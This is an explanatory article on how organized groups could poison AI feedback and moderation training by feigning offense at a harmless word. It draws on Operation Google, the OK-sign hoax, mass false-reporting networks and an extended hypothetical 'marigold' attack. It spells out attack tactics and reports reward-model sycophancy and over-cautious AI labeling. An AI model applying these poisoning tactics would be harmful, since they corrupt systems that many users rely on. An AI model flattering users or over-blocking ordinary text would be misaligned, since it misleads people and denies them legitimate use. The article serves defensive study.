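# Coordinated manufactured offense as an attack on human-feedback and moderation training

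## How human judgments train AI systems, and how they can be poisoned

Coordinated manufactured offense is an attack on AI systems that learn from people what counts as offensive. An organized group pretends to find a harmless word hurtful and reports it as offensive wherever companies collect human judgments, so that a chatbot trained on those judgments avoids the word or a content filter blocks it. The attack is possible because nobody has a complete written rule for offensiveness, so developers gather examples that people have judged and train a model to judge unreviewed text the same way.

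Human judgments reach AI training by three routes. People rate chatbots' answers, people report posts they think break a platform's rules, and paid or volunteer annotators label text. The routes differ considerably in who can take part and in how much the judgments are checked before they are used in training.

### Ratings of chatbot answers

Preference data record which of two answers a person preferred, or whether they gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The comparisons traditionally come from hired annotators who follow written guidelines. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how annotators for Meta's social chat characters read a character's description and the conversation so far, then rank alternative replies by how engaging they are.

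The developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers and whose scores then serve to train the chatbot. Meta's team used a standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the developer scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT, with several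 reward signals weighted against one another. Because a reward model also scores answers that nobody rated, a pattern in the ratings can affect conversations very different from the ones that produced it.

Ordinary users can rate responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down, even if they have opted out of having their conversations used for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Companies usually keep more than the rating. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to user and customer IDs before it uses the feedback. This protects privacy, but it probably also means that Anthropic has to do any search for accounts acting together before it removes the link.

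The weight given to these votes varies even within one company. Nie and colleagues found user reactions noisy despite extensive filtering, so they used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples and kept the annotators' rankings as the main reward. They also removed near-duplicate prompts, limited any one character to 3 percent of the conversations, and filtered answer pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model would not simply learn to favor long replies. None of these steps tests for coordination among raters.

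Another Meta team used more direct feedback from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users leave on about 0.1 percent of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They raised the share of messages with hearts to 10 percent in their million training examples, which gave each heart roughly a hundred times its natural weight relative to messages without one. They did no major filtering and kept adversarial examples, relying on a separate safety reward to limit the damage.

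The chatbot version they trained hardest on this signal drew 28 percent more hearts in a live test. It also said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart when a chat is ending, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. A correlation between one word and users' reactions was enough, without any attack, to change how often the chatbot used the word. A group that staged displeasure would be trying to make a chatbot use certain words less often. Han and colleagues trained on hearts and did not test that. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an added reward signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic.

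### Flags on posts

A flag is a user's report that a post or an answer breaks the rules. On YouTube, any logged-in user can send one, pick a reason, and leave a comment or timestamp for reviewers. YouTube's *Transparency Report* lists about 17.9 million flags for "hateful or abusive" content, more than for any other reason except spam. YouTube gives faster review to government agencies and nongovernmental organizations in a special program because their flags lead to action more often than an average user's.

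YouTube acts on videos that users have flagged only after trained reviewers have examined them. If the reviewers find a violation, YouTube removes the video and uses it to train its automated systems. The training label therefore comes from the reviewer's decision, not the user's flag. A false flag helps determine which videos reviewers see, but it leads to a wrong label only if the reviewer also misjudges the video.

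This route produces a moderation classifier, a model that scores text or video for offensiveness or rule-breaking and triggers blocking, hiding or review. YouTube lets its systems decide alone only when their confidence is high and otherwise sends the item to a person. The social network Bluesky divides the work by type of content. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Gummadi, Weber and Dash (2026) analyzed the 10.6 million labels that Bluesky's moderation service applied in 2025. The service labeled sexual and graphic material automatically within seconds, while more nuanced labels involved more human oversight and took hours or days. The researchers checked by hand and found that about 84 percent of the service's labels were right, but that it had caught only 22 percent of the harmful content. A supposed new slur would presumably go through the slower process, which gives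 a person time to question it.

### Labels from annotators

Annotators supply the most direct judgments, because their task is to say whether a text is offensive. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It has scored comments for "toxicity" between 0 and 1 since 2017, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and closes on December 31, 2026. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that almost 9,000 people rated comments for a data set that Jigsaw released to other developers, with 3 to 10 people rating each comment. A model trained on such data estimates the probability that a person will find a comment toxic.

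Volunteers also supply judgments, sometimes without meaning to. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes a study that tested AI moderators on comments from 95 Reddit communities. The test data paired 500 comments that moderators had removed from each community with comments they had left up. Any removal decision can become a labeled example in this way.

The instructions given to annotators affect how easily manufactured offense can influence their labels. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. In practice, its instructions let raters apply the label if a comment met either part of that definition, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026). A rater could mark a comment as toxic based only on a guess about how others would react.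 An honest annotator who has seen people leave discussions over a word might therefore give the attackers the label they want.

Checking the labels before training does not remove the danger. A false positive is a harmless text that a classifier treats as offensive or unsafe. Early versions of Perspective produced one when they scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's team had already audited the raters' labels for accuracy. A second audit showed that most of the training comments containing identity terms were labeled toxic. The problem was this association between identity terms and toxic labels, which an audit of labels one at a time could easily miss.

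AI models now do part of the labeling. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the practice, cites a project in which three language models, voting by majority, produced 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained on those labels performed about as well as classifiers trained on experts' labels. People still check such output, which can contain many errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared Anthropic's small model Haiku with human labels on 1.25 million news comments. Haiku flagged 18.8 percent of the comments that the human labels counted as harmless. Because toxic comments were rare in the sample, the paper's figures imply that nearly four in five of Haiku's flags were false positives.

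Automated labeling also connects the routes. Kath and colleagues report research in which chatbots tuned on human preferences labeled too much text as abusive, apparently because the tuning had taught them caution. Classifiers can affect language models too. Google, DeepMind and others have used Perspective to remove text it rates as toxic from their language models' training data. Hartmann and colleagues observe that text the classifier wrongly flags as toxic never reaches the new model. Poisoned judgments about a word on one route could therefore cause problems on another, in a system the attackers never touched.

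### Manufactured offense as data poisoning

In manufactured offense, a group agrees to act offended by a word or symbol that its members do not find offensive, in order to change how others treat that word or symbol. Operation Google, a 2016 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan wrote "google" in place of a racial slur, is closely related. Data poisoning means changing a model's behavior by placing misleading examples or labels in its training data. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Manufactured offense becomes data poisoning once the feigned reactions enter the records described above. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on Google's work against abuse, Bursztein (2018) calls the abuse of feedback mechanisms to make a system classify good content as abusive "feedback weaponization".

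Suppose the owners of 200 accounts agree to treat the word "marigold" as a slur, though none of them finds it offensive. They give a thumbs-down to chatbot answers that contain it and flag posts that mention it, and any who find work as annotators label sentences with it as offensive. Everyone else keeps using the word in its ordinary senses, such as the flower or a surname. The attack has worked if a moderation classifier hides "I planted marigolds along the path", or if a chatbot leaves marigolds off a list of plants to grow beside tomatoes even though it has learned that gardeners plant them there.

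Security researchers classify attacks on learning systems along three axes, which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues set out in a 2008 study of how to make a spam filter block legitimate mail. The first axis is influence. A *causative* attack changes the model by altering its training data, while an *exploratory* attack leaves the model unchanged and sends it carefully chosen inputs, such as a slur spelled with digits to get past a trained filter. The second is the type of error. An *integrity* attack causes false negatives, so forbidden material gets through, and an *availability* attack causes false positives, so legitimate material is blocked. The third is specificity, since an attack may be *targeted* at one type of content or *indiscriminate*.

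The marigold campaign is a causative, targeted availability attack, which means it works through training data to cause false positives on a single target. It is hard to notice because a filter that errs only on marigolds keeps nearly the same overall accuracy as before. If the 200 accounts attacked half the words in the dictionary, the filter would fail for everyone and its operators would soon investigate.

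NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses these terms differently. It reserves "availability breakdown" for attacks that disrupt other people's access to a system's services, and classifies targeted poisoning as an "integrity violation" because it makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. The classification doesn't change the attack, but the older terms separate wrongful blocking from wrongful passing, which is the distinction that matters here.

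### What the attacker controls

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. In this one, the attacker controls some accounts and the judgments they give. The accounts form a bloc, meaning they follow a common plan when they rate or flag. Some may be sybil accounts, which one person or group runs while posing as many independent people. The attacker has no access to the code, the model's internal parameters or the annotators' instructions, and normally doesn't know how the company weighs or filters feedback.

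The attacker also doesn't usually write the answers being rated. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this limit by treating each training record as a prompt x, a response y and a feedback label f. An ordinary user chooses x and f, but the model always produces y. The user can still influence the response through the prompt. For example, a user can ask the chatbot to pick at random between two sentences and then reward only one of them. In the marigold example, the attacker may not need this trick, since any question about summer bedding plants should bring up the word.

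In the spam-filter study, by contrast, Nelson and colleagues let their attacker write the body of an email freely but assumed that the victim would always label it as spam. A bloc that rates chatbot answers supplies the labels but has little control over the text. Flagging gives a bloc more control, because the same accounts can write posts that use "marigold" as an insult and then report them, so the reviewer sees what looks like a genuine case of abuse.

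All of this depends on what Nelson and colleagues call the contamination assumption, that the attacker can get some material into the training data. The assumption is most plausible for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, provided the company trains on them. It is less plausible for flags where a trained reviewer checks them before they are used for training. To attack through annotation work, attackers must first get hired or join the volunteers, but the labels they then give count directly as training data.

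### Why anyone would do it

Commercial rivalry is the most obvious motive. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who poisons a spam filter so that it blocks competing bids. Bursztein lists taking down the competition, revenge and covering one's tracks among the reasons Google had seen for weaponized feedback. If Marigold were a company, a classifier that hid its name would suppress customers' discussion of it without anyone having to argue against the product. Political groups could want to suppress an opponent's name or slogan in the same way. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that poisoned feedback from the public could bias a reward model toward particular demographic groups or political entities.

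Other attackers may care less about the word than about weakening the filter. A filter that blocks gardeners looks absurd, and enough such mistakes could persuade a platform to loosen it or switch it off, which would help people whose real slurs it had been catching. A chatbot that refuses ordinary requests also embarrasses its maker. Companies already worry about false refusals without any attack, and one of the two questions Nie and colleagues consistently asked their annotators was whether a reply was a false refusal.

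Some people would also poison feedback for fun. Bursztein recalls that in 2017 a group of 4chan users tried to lower the rating of CNN's app by leaving thousands of one-star reviews. Campaigns like that need little money and no technical skill, only enough people willing to give the same rating.

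## How organized groups turn a harmless word into an offensive one

A group can stage offense at a word by using it with open hostility, as though it were a slur, or by pretending to be hurt when other people use it normally. Users of 4chan tried the first method with the word "google" in 2016 and the second with the OK hand sign in 2017.

Hostile use adds new text to the training data. If the marigold group posts "send the marigolds back where they came from", an annotator who marks the post as offensive is right, and so is a stranger who reports it in good faith. The harm comes later, if a model trained on many such posts learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Feigned hurt requires no new text, because group members can falsely mark other people's sentences about flower beds as offensive. An auditor who compares labels with texts might catch these false labels, but would find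 the labels on the hostile posts correct. A group that feigns hurt may also change the instructions that all annotators follow, before any labeling begins, by persuading a company or a respected charity that the word wounds people.

### Operation Google

In 2016 Jigsaw was developing Conversation AI, a project to detect abusive comments, which later led to Perspective. On September 22, users in a thread on /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, proposed sabotaging the project by writing "Google" in place of a slur for Black people and using other brand names for other groups, such as "Skype" for Jews and "Skittle" for Muslims. Kantrowitz, in *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, found the discussion under a link about Jigsaw's work. Some participants cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as an example of how racists could manipulate an AI system.

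At least at first, the participants did not want to keep the code secret. According to their posts, which Couts used to reconstruct the plan in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, they hoped Google's tools would learn to link the brand names with the slurs they replaced, so that Google would censor its own name. That could work only if other people understood the words as abuse, since otherwise nobody would label the posts as abusive. Many users then began using the code in earnest to get insults past moderators. This use was an exploratory attack, whereas the original plan was a causative one.

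According to the New Statesman, some participants soon acknowledged that the AI might use context to tell an insult from a mention of the company. Their fallback was to make "Google" a real slur as revenge, which would hurt the brand whatever the filter did. One poster told the others to use the word casually on social media and "Act as if it's already a thing", and predicted that within a month or two Google would be stuck with a slur for a name. Others worried that "normies", the forum's term for ordinary people, would never join in. Some 4chan users opposed the operation, either because they saw it as self-censorship or because they thought it was stupid.

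The worry about ordinary people was justified. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a measurement study of /pol/, found that "google" appeared there at more than five times its normal rate after the thread was posted, but the surge had subsided by September 26. People on the board kept using the code words less often, and their use of the slurs the words were supposed to replace did not noticeably change. The researchers also searched a 1 percent sample of public tweets for five of the campaign's hashtags. On the busiest day, the most common hashtag appeared in 5 of 3 million sampled tweets, which suggests about 500 across Twitter.

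Nobody appears to have shown that the campaign affected Google's filter. The New Statesman called the outcome unclear at the time, and the measurement study covered 4chan and other sites where its users were active. Couts predicted that the plan would fail because Google did not use Conversation AI in its search engine and because the tool could tell racist uses of "Google" from ordinary ones. The second reason seems to overestimate the tool. In a Wired journalist's test, mentioned by the New Statesman, it scored the phrase "I shit you not" 98 out of 100 as a personal attack, and Perspective later made the same kind of mistake with "I am a gay man". A better explanation is probably that the campaign was small and short, and that hostile tweets could affect the filter only if Jigsaw collected them and had people label them.

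The nearest thing to a measured effect comes from a different classifier. In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) collected tweets containing the code words for about a month from September 23, 2016, and labeled 1,048 as hateful and 951 as harmless. They trained a simple model that used the words in each tweet but not their order. In cross-validation, it wrongly marked 236 of the 951 harmless tweets (about 25 percent) as hateful and correctly identified 83 percent of the hateful ones.

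At those rates, if 10,000 people on a real platform mentioned Skype innocently for every 100 who used it as an insult, the model would flag about 2,480 harmless tweets and 83 hateful ones, so 97 percent of its flags would be false positives. But every tweet in the experiment contained a code word, so the model had to rely heavily on the surrounding words. The result shows how hard it was for a basic classifier to separate the two uses, but not how much the campaign damaged a filter already in service. Modern language models also use context far better than a word list can.

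### The OK hand sign

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which tracks extremist groups in the United States, traces the campaign of feigned offense at the OK hand sign to an anonymous 4chan post in February 2017 (*How the “OK” Symbol Became a Popular Trolling Gesture*, 2017). The poster announced "Operation O-KKK" and asked others to flood social media with claims that the sign was a white supremacist symbol. A graphic showed how the fingers could be read as the letters W and P, for "white power". Participants created fake e-mail and Twitter accounts, used hashtags such as #NotOkay, and wrote to journalists and civil rights organizations, including the ADL.

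The campaign faded after a few days but revived in late April, when two pro-Trump media figures made the sign for a photograph in the White House briefing room. A reporter tweeted that it was a white power gesture, and The Independent ran a story about the accusation. BuzzFeed News found a 4chan thread titled "We successfully false flagged" in which users celebrated that story, and noticed that The Independent had cited an ADL database entry for a different, two-handed gesture. BuzzFeed News concluded that these campaigns almost always aim for outside legitimization. A few journalists who believed the claim helped the hoaxers more than a large number of fake accounts would have.

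The publicity led right-wing activists to start making the sign in photographs to provoke their opponents, and some white supremacists joined them. When the ADL updated its article in September 2018, it still answered "Not quite" to the question of whether the gesture had become a common white supremacist sign. By 2019, according to the ADL's database entry, *Okay Hand Gesture*, at least some white supremacists seemed to mean it sincerely. In March of that year, the man accused of the Christchurch mosque shootings flashed it in court.

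The ADL listed the OK hand sign as a hate symbol in September 2019. Its spokesman Oren Segal stressed in MPR News' *The 'OK' hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate* (2019) that most people would still use it only to mean "OK". The database entry gives the same warning and adds that since 2017 many people have been falsely accused of racism for making the gesture. The Chicago Cubs banned a fan for life over the sign, as the Washington Examiner's *Anti-Defamation League labels ‘OK’ hand gesture as racist* reports. The Daily Dot collected reactions to the listing, including the objection that it would encourage hoaxers, who had already tried milk and a polar bear emoji, to move on to more symbols.

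The hoaxers may have built on an earlier use of the sign. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which also monitors extremists, notes that the far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos was using it on social media as early as 2015. But he was one provocateur, and nearly everyone else took the gesture to mean "fine".

### The slur cascade and its critics

In *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*, the blogger Scott Alexander proposes a way that calling a word offensive can make it offensive. His main example is the short form of "Japanese", which in his account began with equally common friendly and hostile uses. During the Second World War, Americans used short forms in emotional speech, and most emotional speech about the Japanese was negative, so perhaps 60 percent of the word's uses became hostile. Then someone remarked that it sounded hostile. People who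 didn't want to seem hostile stopped using it, and people who did want to used it more, which raised the hostile share to about 95 percent.

Each decent person who stops using the word makes it a more reliable sign of hostility, which gives the others a stronger reason to stop. Once 99 percent have stopped, the new meaning is stable. Anyone who still uses the word is either very ignorant or trying to offend, and listeners are right to assume that. Alexander calls this a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true if people believe it. His percentages are illustrative.

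A word's share of hostile uses can rise without any increase in insults if friendly users abandon it. Suppose people write "marigold" in a friendly sense 10,000 times a week and attackers use it as an insult 50 times, making about 0.5 percent of uses hostile. If 99 percent of the friendly uses disappear because gardeners switch to another name, 100 remain, and the same 50 insults make up a third of the total. The word would then be good statistical evidence of hostility for a classifier trained on those posts.

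Alexander objects to starting such cascades over words that hurt nobody, such as "field work," which a social work department at the University of Southern California dropped because of possible racist connotations. He says he usually gives up a word about 70 percent of the way through a cascade. He thinks the outcome is settled by 50 percent, but he holds out longer to make success annoying for the people pushing the change. He exempts changes made for good reasons, and thinks Americans were right to abandon the wartime word for the Japanese.

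A reply on an online forum, *Scott Alexander is wrong about slurs*, argues that this picture misrepresents how names for minorities change. Its main examples, "gay" and "Black", have been in wide use since the 1960s, and in each case the group chose the word to replace one outsiders had imposed. The author says that such changes are slow and place little burden on other people. The author also says that words become taboo because people use them offensively, and that no harmless word has ever become taboo just because someone declared it to be. Alexander's defenders answered that he objected only to efforts to make people ashamed of words that had offended no one, not to groups choosing their own names.

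One commenter described three ways a cascade can start: people begin using a word with hostile intent, the group it describes comes to prefer another name, or someone decides to be offended without a very good reason. The commenter would give up a word early if hostile use had started the cascade and hold out longer if the offense seemed arbitrary. The commenter also argued that fear of sounding prejudiced nearly always finishes a cascade but can hardly start one, because listeners can't infer anything about a speaker from a word that everyone uses.

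An organized group can start a cascade that would not have begun on its own. Participants in Operation Google imitated hostile use, while those behind the OK hoax posed as people who had taken offense. If platforms follow the commenter's sensible rule and react fastest to words that people use with hostility, attackers will probably do better by posting insults than by complaining. The OK sign is some evidence against the claim that a harmless expression never becomes taboo by declaration, but it does not refute it. White supremacists had taken up the sign by the time the ADL listed it, and the cascade stalled far short of 99 percent because most people never stopped using the sign innocently.

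### Prohibition and resemblance

Philosophers of language disagree about what makes a slur offensive, and the answer affects what attackers would need to do. Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore hold that a slur offends mainly because it is prohibited. In *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, Bolinger summarizes their view as saying that once a taboo exists, using the word shows flagrant disregard for the wishes of the people it targets. Bolinger herself argues that a speaker who chooses a slur when a neutral word is available signals that she endorses the slur and its associations.

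If Anderson and Lepore are right, a convincing ban may be enough to make a word offensive, and a blocklist or an entry in a database of hate symbols could help create the offense it records. The attackers would have to pass as the people the word supposedly targets, though, because the taboo gets its force from those people's wishes. On Bolinger's account, "marigold" is a difficult target as long as gardeners have no other common name for the flower, since speakers express no preference by using the only word available. A campaign that also promoted a polite replacement would be more dangerous.

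Some words come to be seen as offensive with much less organized effort. *Offence-Presumptive Terms* (Heffer, 2024) describes ordinary but uncommon words that listeners presume to be offensive because they sound like offensive ones. The best-known is an old adjective meaning "stingy" that resembles the N-word but has no historical connection to it. In 1999 David Howard, the director of a city agency in Washington, used it about his budget. Colleagues complained, and the mayor accepted his resignation. Heffer, a linguist who advises on such disputes, also worked on a formal complaint about the verb "kneecap", used figuratively to mean "cripple".

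Heffer attributes the mistake to listeners who half-know a word, guess its meaning from similar words, and seldom check. The hurt can be real even though the speaker meant no harm. A formal complaint then primes the personnel department to see the word as offensive. An annotator asked "is this toxic?" about a rare word is similarly primed, so a group that chose such a word might get many wrong labels from honest people. Heffer is also optimistic, arguing that taboos spread more slowly and unevenly than linguists have often assumed, and that they can reverse. People still use the adjective that led to Howard losing his job, partly because each new complaint reminds the public what it means.

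### How a minority can change what others say

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a determined minority must be to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a face in a picture. The researchers paid them if the names matched and penalized them if not. Participants could not see how large the group was or what anyone except their partner had chosen. Every group soon settled on one name.

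The researchers then added confederates who always pushed a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up 21 percent of the population or less, an average of only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 percent or more, a majority adopted it. Where confederates made up 25 to 27 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the others switched. In one pair of groups, one additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

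Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal threshold. Their participants had no attachment to the old name and earned money by matching each new partner, whereas people who have said "marigold" all their lives would give it up less easily. The researchers' model predicts that changing a convention people favor would take a somewhat larger minority. Reaching a given percentage also takes more accounts on a larger platform. The 200 marigold accounts would make up 25 percent of a forum with 800 active members but a negligible part of a site with millions. An attack on social usage would therefore make most sense in a small community, such as a gardening forum, from which the new taboo might spread.

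People who go along with a group's claim that a word is offensive can also help enforce it, even if they privately disagree. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports three experiments on people who enforce rules they privately reject. In the first, participants at a wine tasting decided whether to go along with a group verdict they had reason to doubt, then judged the other tasters. Those who had given in publicly criticized the one person who dissented. The second found the same pattern when participants evaluated an academic text. The third showed that observers take enforcement as evidence of real conviction.

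People who follow a norm out of fear have a reason to scold others for breaking it, because merely conforming looks suspicious and scolding helps them seem sincere. The scolding adds to the pressure on others, who then have the same reason to scold. In an earlier computer model by Centola, Willer and Macy, a very small fraction of true believers could start such a spiral in a vulnerable population. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan argue in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that groups will enforce norms as long as they have insecure members.

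In a manufactured-offense campaign, some complaints about a word may therefore come from people who have no link to the attackers and do not mind the word themselves. Exposing the hoax may not stop them, because they would still fear looking prejudiced. This fear depends on having an audience, so it could produce angry replies, public complaints and perhaps cautious labels from annotators whose employer reviews their work. It gives people little reason to leave a private thumbs-down, so ratings of chatbot answers should be less affected.

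### When the correct label changes during the attack

Staged offense can become real, so a label that is wrong when someone gives it may be right a year later. In early 2017, a moderator would have been mistaken to treat the OK sign as hateful because of the complaints then arriving. By March 2019, a small number of uses had become hateful, so it would have been wrong to ignore the sign in every setting because it had begun as a hoax. Most photographs of the sign were harmless throughout that period, and only context could show which uses were hateful.

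Bolinger distinguishes offense that someone actually takes, offense that is rational given what the listener knows, and offense that the utterance morally warrants. A group that fakes its reaction takes no offense. A bystander who has read about the campaign may reasonably take offense at a gardener's innocent remark, even though the remark doesn't morally warrant it. All of these cases can produce the same flag or thumbs-down, so the rating alone doesn't show which one occurred.

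Even if a company can therefore tell from rating patterns that certain accounts acted together, it still has to work out what the word now means. Deleting the group's labels could remove some that have since become correct, while keeping them could preserve errors about older text. It would be safest to store each label with the date and the surrounding conversation, so that annotators could judge a disputed word again as its use changed. A company's own filter can also speed up the cascade if it hides ordinary posts about marigolds early on, because those friendly uses keep the word harmless.

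### What organized groups can do in 2026

The spread of forum slang to a mass audience is now well documented. In August 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, published *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), a study of about 305,000 antisemitic posts from more than 15 platforms. ISD collected candidate posts with roughly 1,000 keywords between September 2025 and March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. About a quarter of the posts came from 4chan. Because ISD kept only 20 percent of the material it collected there, Benzoni estimates the true share at closer to 60 percent.

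Benzoni describes four stages, with a term to illustrate each:

- Insults ending in an openly homophobic suffix stay mostly on 4chan, because nobody can pass them off as harmless.
- "Gorillion", a made-up number that mocks the Holocaust's death toll, circulated quietly on forums for years and then surged on X after the war in Gaza began in October 2023.
- "Goyslop" began as a conspiracy theory about Jews and processed food and became a general insult for junk food and bad television. One wellness creator used it in 37 videos in six months.
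- The suffix "-maxxing" came from misogynist forums and is now everyday slang for improving something, which extremists have begun to reclaim in antisemitic compounds.

This is close to the reverse of manufactured offense, since hateful terms come to look innocent. Most new terms never spread beyond the forums, and those that did needed a war or popular influencers, so the study does not show that a group can make a chosen word spread on demand. It still gives moderators reason to take warnings about innocent-looking words seriously. Blocklists lag behind new terms, and Benzoni argues that systems that compare meanings also miss them, because the terms closely resemble normal talk about food and entertainment. He recommends treating a sudden mainstream spike in long-dormant forum vocabulary as an early warning. This is reasonable, but a group could try to trigger such a warning by producing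 a spike of hostile uses of a harmless word.

Other groups now organize openly to corrupt AI systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community devoted to data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Members' posts led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state for a time that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit considers the community satire and has taken no action against it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them bad material. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January 2026 that gives website owners links to faulty code. Owners can hide the links in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers collect the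 code.

Businesses use similar methods for profit. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that companies selling peptides spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence the answers customers get from ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

All of these groups target web text rather than ratings. The rabies story may not have involved training, since an AI search summary can repeat a false post it has just retrieved. Still, 46,000 followers is a large pool for recruiting 200 raters, even if few would take part. These groups may target web text partly because they can see whether it works. Anyone could ask DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead, but a user who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down usually can't find out whether it changed anything.

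## Mass false reporting and the samples it sends to reviewers

Someone who flags a post can often check later whether it is still up. A group that files false reports can therefore learn by trial and error, which a group rating chatbot answers can hardly do. Organized groups have filed false reports for years, mostly to silence particular people. Their reports could also put wrong labels into a moderation classifier's training data, depending largely on which reviewers' decisions the platform keeps.

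### From the click to the training set

When a user reports a post, the platform puts it in a queue, and a person or an automated system decides the case. The author may then appeal, and the platform may store the outcome as a training label.

Reporting takes a bloc almost no effort. On Reddit, a user picks one of 14 kinds of violation in a single step, as Shim and Jhaver (2024) describe in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*. They had 2,936 people try different reporting forms and found that a text box for comments made people feel they had more of a say. A bloc could use such a box to argue in 200 reports that "marigold" is a slur, priming the reviewer to see it as one.

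*Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) reports that YouTube thanks users for a flag and tells them nothing more, while Facebook lets them look up the status of past flags. Facebook's openness is fairer to honest users, but it also shows attackers which of their complaints succeeded.

A coordinated group of accounts has its greatest influence on the review queue. Platforms receive too many posts to review them all, so they use flags to decide which to review first. If 200 accounts flag 25 posts each, reviewers may have to judge 5,000 posts about marigolds that nobody would otherwise have sent them.

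A bloc has less power over the decision itself, unless the platform bases that decision on the number of reports. If a platform hides any post that gets 20 reports, 20 accounts can get any post hidden. Bursztein warns against any direct loop between feedback and penalties and advises companies to check first whether the feedback is authentic, then combine it with other signals.

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the author files one, so a bloc would benefit from targeting people who post rarely and may not appeal. The bloc has no access to the last stage, where the platform chooses which decisions to store.

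### Evidence that groups do this

By 2018, Google had seen attackers weaponize feedback often enough that Bursztein told designers to expect it with any feedback mechanism. The evidence included a black-market post on how to "use Google" to take out a competitor.

The clearest attempts to corrupt training data came from spammers, who made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Their aim was the opposite of manufactured offense, since they wanted the filter to let forbidden material through, but the attempts still show that organized groups will file false reports in bulk to skew a classifier's training. Bursztein does not say whether any of the four succeeded.

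Evidence from social media mostly concerns attacks on people. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government (Gleicher, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, 2021). Its members submitted hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets. They relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a search for fake identities alone could have missed many of them. A Meta official explained in FX Empire's *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists* that many operators also posed as their targets and then reported the real accounts as impostors.

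Two networks that Meta removed in 2022 came closer to manufactured offense, because they falsely accused people of hate speech, among other things. In one, about 200 accounts run from Russia reported people mostly in Ukraine and Russia. They coordinated mainly in a cooking-themed Facebook group with about 50 members (Euronews, 2022). The other, described in Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), had about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages in Indonesia. Its members replaced letters with numbers when they posted about their targets, to avoid detection.

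Ordinary fans have organized in the same way. Zhang and colleagues cite a case study of the Chinese network Weibo, where fans openly coordinated reports against posts that criticized their idols.

These cases show that groups of the necessary size exist and will lie about hate speech, but not that anyone has used flags to train a classifier to treat a harmless word as offensive. Meta said the networks were trying to silence people or get them removed from Facebook. A false impersonation complaint wouldn't affect how a text classifier treats a word, but a false hate-speech complaint could if a reviewer upheld it and the platform trained on the decision.

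Meta still prohibits the misuse of its reporting systems to harass, intimidate or silence others, but its recent disclosures leave the scale of the problem unclear. Its total of more than 200 takedowns since 2017 combines mass-reporting networks with influence operations, spying and harassment campaigns. None of the five threat areas in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) is devoted to mass reporting.

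That report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes the owners were storing them to use later, when they would look established. The report discusses them under fraud, but old-looking accounts would suit mass false reporting just as well. Meta also says it filters content from known influence operations out of its AI training data. Such a filter would catch posts the attackers wrote, but not necessarily the labels that resulted from their complaints about other people's posts.

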